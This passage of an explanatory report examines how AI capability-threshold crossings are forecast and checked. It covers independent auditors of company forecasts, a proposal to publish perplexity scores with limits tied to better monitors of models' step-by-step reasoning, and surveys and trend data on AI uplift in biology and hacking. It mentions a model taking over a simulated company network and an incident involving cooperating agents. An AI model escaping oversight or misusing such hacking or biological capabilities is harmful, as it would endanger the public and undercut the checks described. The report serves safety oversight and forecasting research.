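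An auditor with access to unreleased models could report a threshold crossing that the developer had not announced, or confirm that the developer had tested properly. For Astra, OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations before release, but the company still chooses many of the testers and decides when they can start.

Auditors could also solve the problem of failed forecasts going unrecorded. Before each round of tests, a company could give an auditor a dated forecast for every threshold, along with the exact definition it would use. The auditor would keep the forecasts confidential and later publish how many came true. Advance notice of a crossing that never happened would then count against the company, and the company could not quietly change a threshold's definition after making its forecast. The public would also learn how often a company expected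 a crossing without announcing it.

An auditor checking a company's forecasts would need the right to publish without the company's approval. The auditor should also run some tests itself, since a company that makes a forecast and also judges whether it came true could make the same mistake both times. Even then, an audit would be more conclusive in cybersecurity than in biology, where uplift takes much longer to measure.

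### Perplexity as an earlier signal

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This signal wouldn't depend on choosing the right dangerous-capability test. Developers would also agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

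Perplexity mainly tracks pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the score is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

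A lower score means better predictions. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) is exp(−log-perplexity). The table lists the scores from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* alongside these probabilities, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
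|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that OpenAI began using on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Perplexity could give earlier notice because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before later training has brought out most of the model's skills. Measuring it requires no human volunteers, and it remains useful after models have outgrown a particular biology or hacking test. It can also cover unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that has pulled further ahead of GPT-6.2.

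Perplexity may also be a better guide than computing power, which the Californian and European rules rely on. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model counts as smaller under a computing limit, but its perplexity stays the same.

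Perplexity can't provide a warning about a particular danger. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz also questions how much the scores explain, since many things about AI models improve together over time. Governments might learn from a falling score that they should prepare for something new, but not whether to protect hospitals from hackers or watch for biological weapons.

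#### Gains that perplexity misses

OpenAI's own record shows a larger weakness in alarms based on perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity alarm would probably not have gone off before OpenAI made its first High designation in biology in July 2025, although that designation was precautionary and may itself have been a false alarm.

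In cybersecurity the timing was better. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, the generation in which OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking. But two models with almost the same perplexity can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, have similar scores, yet GPT-5.5 could take over one of AISI's simulated company networks, which no model had managed before April 2026.

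Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and proposes using it along with other measurements. Those other measurements are essential if perplexity is used to limit development, because a company could otherwise stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into reasoning, tools and groups of cooperating agents. The Hugging Face breach suggests how much difference cooperation between agents could make on its own.

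#### Comparing and checking the scores

Different companies' scores are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, and the total of −ln p is 250 for each. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.83 and 1.00, a difference that looks as large as several years of progress at OpenAI. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.25 nats (about 0.36 bits) per byte.

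OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which suits a company that cares about programming but may not represent biology or ordinary language. Infocom notes that outsiders can't verify the scores without that code. Mowshowitz reports that the policy researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

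Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models directly if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, using the same way of splitting text, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, described this access as a special case and expects a wider scheme to need other test sets and scores in bits per byte. An independent body could keep those test sets secret and run the models itself, so that developers could not train on the answers or choose which results to report.

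Setting a limit would be difficult even with comparable scores, because text is never completely predictable and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible score to produce larger gains in ability, so a model could gain dangerous abilities shortly before reaching a limit that looks cautious.

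OpenAI's proposal does not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It also does not specify who would verify that developers had met the safety milestone required to go further. Pachocki's only example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra of METR still welcomed the publication and hopes that other companies will follow. Even without an agreed limit, if each developer published scores regularly, outsiders could see when pretraining was speeding up, including in unreleased models. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also more specific than most company notices, because it gives a measurable point at which to look for new abilities. To make the forecast testable, OpenAI would have to say beforehand what would count as "transformative" and publish the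 result even if nothing remarkable appeared.

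## How well outsiders have predicted crossings and their consequences

People outside the AI companies have tried to forecast when a company will declare that a model has crossed a threshold, when a model will have the dangerous capability, and how much harm will follow. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post, predicted that models would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons by late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already switched on their safeguards for that capability when the post appeared, but it described the models as "not quite there yet".

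The three kinds of forecast also differ in how easily anyone can check them. Forecasts of announcements are easy to check because announcements have dates. Checking a forecast about a capability requires a good test of whether the capability exists. A forecast of harm may concern something so rare that decades could pass without showing who was right.

### When a company will declare a crossing

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded. They estimated, among other things, the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. OpenAI was then using its first framework, which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with what happened.

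| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| CBRN weapons, Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, Medium to High | 40% | Unresolved, because OpenAI removed the category | None |

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome:

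Brier score = (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a wrong forecast made with complete confidence scores 1. The three forecasts that can be scored average 0.26, so the median forecast did very slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

Three questions are far too few to conclude that the respondents lacked skill. If the true chances had been 60%, 65% and 30%, and the outcomes were independent, a forecaster who gave exactly those numbers would still have about a 40% chance of scoring worse than someone who said 50% every time. The questions also all concerned OpenAI's judgements in one year, so a single surprise about the company could have affected more than one of them.

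The average also depends on how the organisers treated the CBRN question. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous, because OpenAI had just replaced the framework and now tracked biological and chemical risks differently. The organisers eventually counted it as a Yes. Without it, the average would have been 0.14, which looks like good forecasting.

Epoch AI looked at the reasons some respondents gave for their low CBRN forecasts. Many doubted that a model could develop a truly new kind of threat or would give people with basic training enough help to create a known one, which were the two ways to reach High under the old definition. Some may have thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk.

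OpenAI's biology designations in 2025 were precautionary, so to predict the announcement, the respondents needed to estimate when OpenAI would no longer be able to rule the capability out. Their prediction was wrong, but they may still have judged correctly what the models could do. The evidence is therefore not enough to support Epoch AI's conclusion that the respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

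AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. They put the chance of a High rating at only 30%, even though about three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

#### Forecasting the wording

Forecasters can disagree about whether a predicted event has happened when the announcement is cautiously worded. The Manifold prediction market question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a statement made "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Anthropic's May 2025 announcement about Opus 4 was hedged, because the company said it could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 safeguards.

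*AI and Biological Risk* lists a question with the same title at 37%, at least two months after Anthropic activated those safeguards. It also lists the question about OpenAI's CBRN rating at 65%, although OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. By then, both numbers partly measured how people expected the rules to be interpreted.

The same difficulty may arise with Anthropic's upper thresholds. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* requires a formal public statement before 21 May 2027 for a Yes. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic said in a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and that it based this on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on what its current models had been observed to do. FutureSearch considers the document a strong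 precursor but not enough for a Yes, and a reader who saw only the eventual answer would not know how much it had depended on that decision.

#### Forecasts from one or two people

Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts, has questions about several company thresholds, but some have drawn very few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which concerns CBRN-4, lists an estimate of October 2027 from three forecasters. Only two people had forecast Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research, with estimates of August 2027 for level 4 and February 2028 for level 5. Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds, so these forecasts may be hard to score.

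Some of the questions about OpenAI had only one forecaster. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) lists April 2026 for High in biology. The question opened on 1 July 2025, and OpenAI made the designation that month. For cybersecurity, Metaculus lists 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. The actual dates were 5 February 2026 for High, about two and a half months earlier, and 1 September 2026 for Critical, nearly eight months earlier.

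All three crossings came sooner than forecast, but one person's forecasts don't show how accurate forecasters are in general. Later in 2025, anyone could have improved on the estimate of when cybersecurity would reach the High threshold, because OpenAI's score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

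Metaculus had 45 forecasters for OpenAI's thresholds on AI self-improvement, with estimates of December 2028 for reaching High and September 2031 for Critical. Other subjects attract more people. A question about the best score on Epoch AI's general capability index by 30 April 2026 had 143 forecasters, according to Metaculus. They expected 164 points and the result was 159, so they overestimated progress on that occasion.

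The Metaculus date for CBRN-4 came from three people and the forecast for the capability index came from 143, but a newspaper could quote both in the same way. Having more forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy, but with only two or three, one person's mistake is unlikely to be offset by someone else's.

### When the capability will exist

Forecasters have both greatly underestimated and greatly overestimated AI models in biology. They expected models to take years to reach a test score that one model had nearly reached already, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than the models did.

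The first mistaken forecast comes from a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median respondent thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, until after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025).

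By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team, so the median respondent's forecast was off by more than five years. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability in the study, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without language models. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three.

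| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' medians for novices with models were too high, and the trial's small size doesn't explain the error. Even if the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been less than 1%.

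The virologists knew the work best but gave the least accurate forecasts of the success rates. However, a capability threshold usually depends on uplift, meaning how much models raise the success rate, and on that measure the virologists look more accurate than the superforecasters. The virologists' median forecasts with and without models imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The actual rate was slightly lower with models. The groups were small, and the institute cautions against drawing firm conclusions from one result about which kind of expertise works best.

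#### Why people underrate scores and overrate practical help

These mistakes are easier to reconcile because the virology test measured the model alone, while the trial measured what novices could do with a model's help.

People can underestimate future test scores by focusing on how hard the test is and overlooking how fast scores have been rising. Epoch AI found this in the AI Digest survey, where the median respondent expected the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking problems, to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. Some respondents who explained their answers stressed the difficulty of the problems without extrapolating from earlier results. Many also thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

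The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). It was furthest below the actual result on Cybench, the closest of the survey's five tests to a dangerous capability.

Forecasts of practical help can go wrong in the other direction because small errors multiply across steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the three core tasks, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three is then 0.5³, or 12.5%. If models raise the chance for each task to 65%, the chance of completing all three rises to 27.5%. The median forecasts for the trial were almost the same as these figures, although there's no evidence that anyone calculated the forecasts this way.

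On the same simple assumption, the actual results correspond to a success rate of about 40% per task without models and 37% with them. A forecaster who overestimated the success rate for each task by 28 percentage points would have predicted five times as many successes as there were. The real tasks varied in difficulty and were not independent, but the example shows how a reasonable guess about each task can produce a poor forecast of the overall result.

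Experts may also forget how much they had to learn before a task became routine. This would explain why the virologists expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet, but the survey didn't test this.

Epoch AI cites the institute's 2025 study as a sign that experts drastically underestimated uplift. But those experts were surprised by the model's own score, and forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed in a real laboratory. Becoming more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI in general would not correct both mistakes.

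After learning the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. They had all seen the same result and each other's predictions, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could produce more uplift, and repeating the trial would be a good test of both views.

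### How much harm will follow

In the 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for conditional forecasts, meaning the chance of an event if something else turns out to be true. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimates were:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
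| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year.

The safeguards would cut the added risk in the influenza example by almost 90%, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. But the experts assumed that the safeguards worked together and that companies kept the weights of leading models private. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months. The fall to 0.4% is an estimate of what a full set of policies might achieve, so it doesn't apply to a company that has only added filters.

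The forecasters' later answers cast doubt on the jump to 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 had already met the condition for that jump, so people who agreed with the experts should have raised their estimates close to 1.5%. But the 77 people surveyed about the Active Site trial, who didn't yet know its results, gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028.

The two groups were different, which may explain part of the gap. Some people may not have known about o3's score, while others may have thought the safeguards companies introduced in 2025 offset it. People may also react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to the same one after it has happened and nothing terrible has followed. If so, conditional forecasts will tend to overstate how alarmed the same experts would be by a real crossing.

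The trial changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimates of how likely an outbreak was, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These medians also hide wide disagreement. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Superforecasters also reacted less than experts to the virology score. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 0.7% if AI matched the top team, while the experts' rose fivefold.

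*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from a lone attacker. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave significant help in a study of how attackers would plan and carry out an operation.

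The report estimates about 10,000 expected deaths a year, averaged over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which an epidemic kills about two million people. The author and reviewers both say the estimate is very uncertain. The first condition also has little support so far, since the novices with models in Active Site's trial did 1.4 points worse on a different and probably easier set of tasks.

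Nobody can soon show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate, because a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but by then the forecast would be of little use as a warning.

#### Wider forecasts from mid-2026

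The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a wider range of harms between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

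Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 16 to 18% by that year. Respondents most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone misusing a capability that a company had announced.

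The experts' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years depended heavily on how fast AI progressed. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
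| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures compare whole futures, so they don't isolate the effect of any single crossing. A threshold announcement might make the rapid scenario seem more likely, but the survey didn't measure by how much.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts are easier to check because the FBI publishes reported losses each year. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. If losses kept growing at their average rate from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may be right that growth will slow, but this could also be another case of paying too little attention to a trend.

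Even an accurate forecast of these losses would be a weak test of the cyber thresholds. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase. A model can help with such fraud long before it can break into a well-defended system.

Outsiders can also forecast how governments will react. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released the models, so anyone scoring the forecast strictly will not count this intervention.

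### Extending a trend into the future

Forecasters can also measure past progress and assume that it continues, instead of asking people for their judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does part of this for hacking. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how quickly this length has grown.

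In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. The new models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI estimated the length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Growing from that to eight hours would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

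AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a single jump. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so it can't measure how well the models would do on longer ones. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable, so its results understate what the latest models can do. AISI had fitted the earlier trend carefully, and leaving out any single earlier model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the trend still predicted the next models poorly.

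Other measurements also show rapid growth, but at different rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's broader software tasks. Some disagreement is expected because the studies use different tasks, but the gaps matter when predicting the date a threshold will be crossed. Over two years, ability would grow eightfold with a doubling time of eight months and about 34-fold with one of 4.7 months.

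#### From a doubling time to a threshold

A forecaster must also decide what task length corresponds to the threshold. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can attack and how independently, not by hours of expert work. AISI says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking, could complete tasks of about three hours half the time. Suppose someone had used that figure in February 2026 to predict when a model would reach Critical.

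| Task length assumed for Critical | Date if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Date if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| 12 hours | November 2026 | June 2027 |
| 24 hours | April 2027 | February 2028 |

OpenAI made the announcement on 1 September 2026. A forecaster could have predicted too early or too late a date depending on the assumed length, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which length to use. Changing it from six hours to 24 moves the predicted date by more than nine months, even at the faster rate. The trend is useful for preparing for stronger attacks in general, but it is only weak evidence of when a threshold will be crossed.

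Experienced forecasters can underestimate these trends too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted the task length METR would measure that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too low.

#### The data behind the trends

Forecasters also have less independent data than the number of published results might suggest. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems, up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of computing used to train a model) and a METR measurement of task length. Forecasters need both figures for the same models to predict ability from compute.

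Forecasters can't safely treat these gaps as random. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR measurement. The public therefore knows least about the compute behind the newest closed models, the ones most likely to cross a threshold.

Most of the measurements also came from one source, METR's programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 results that Costa counted (73%). If METR's tasks favoured a certain kind of model, all 52 results could share the same error. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having fewer than two equally important sources.

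Revising a test can change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a doubling time of six months would shorten to about five without any change in the models. With only seven models, the true effect could be much smaller or about twice as large.

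Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its 62 systems are a selected sample, so the percentages may not hold for all models. The audit also covers only public data. Companies know how much computing power their models used and have many unpublished test results, which could let them forecast better than outsiders.

Costa recommends that forecasters specify the exact version of a test and how much computing a model may use during it, and fix their method before checking it against later results. For cyber thresholds, a forecaster could follow this advice now by predicting scores on AISI's new ranges and, separately, the wording of OpenAI's next designation. In biology, outsiders don't yet have a comparable series of measurements. Active Site's trial is the only large public measure of novices' laboratory success with language models, and researchers would have to repeat it with newer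 models before anyone could estimate a trend.
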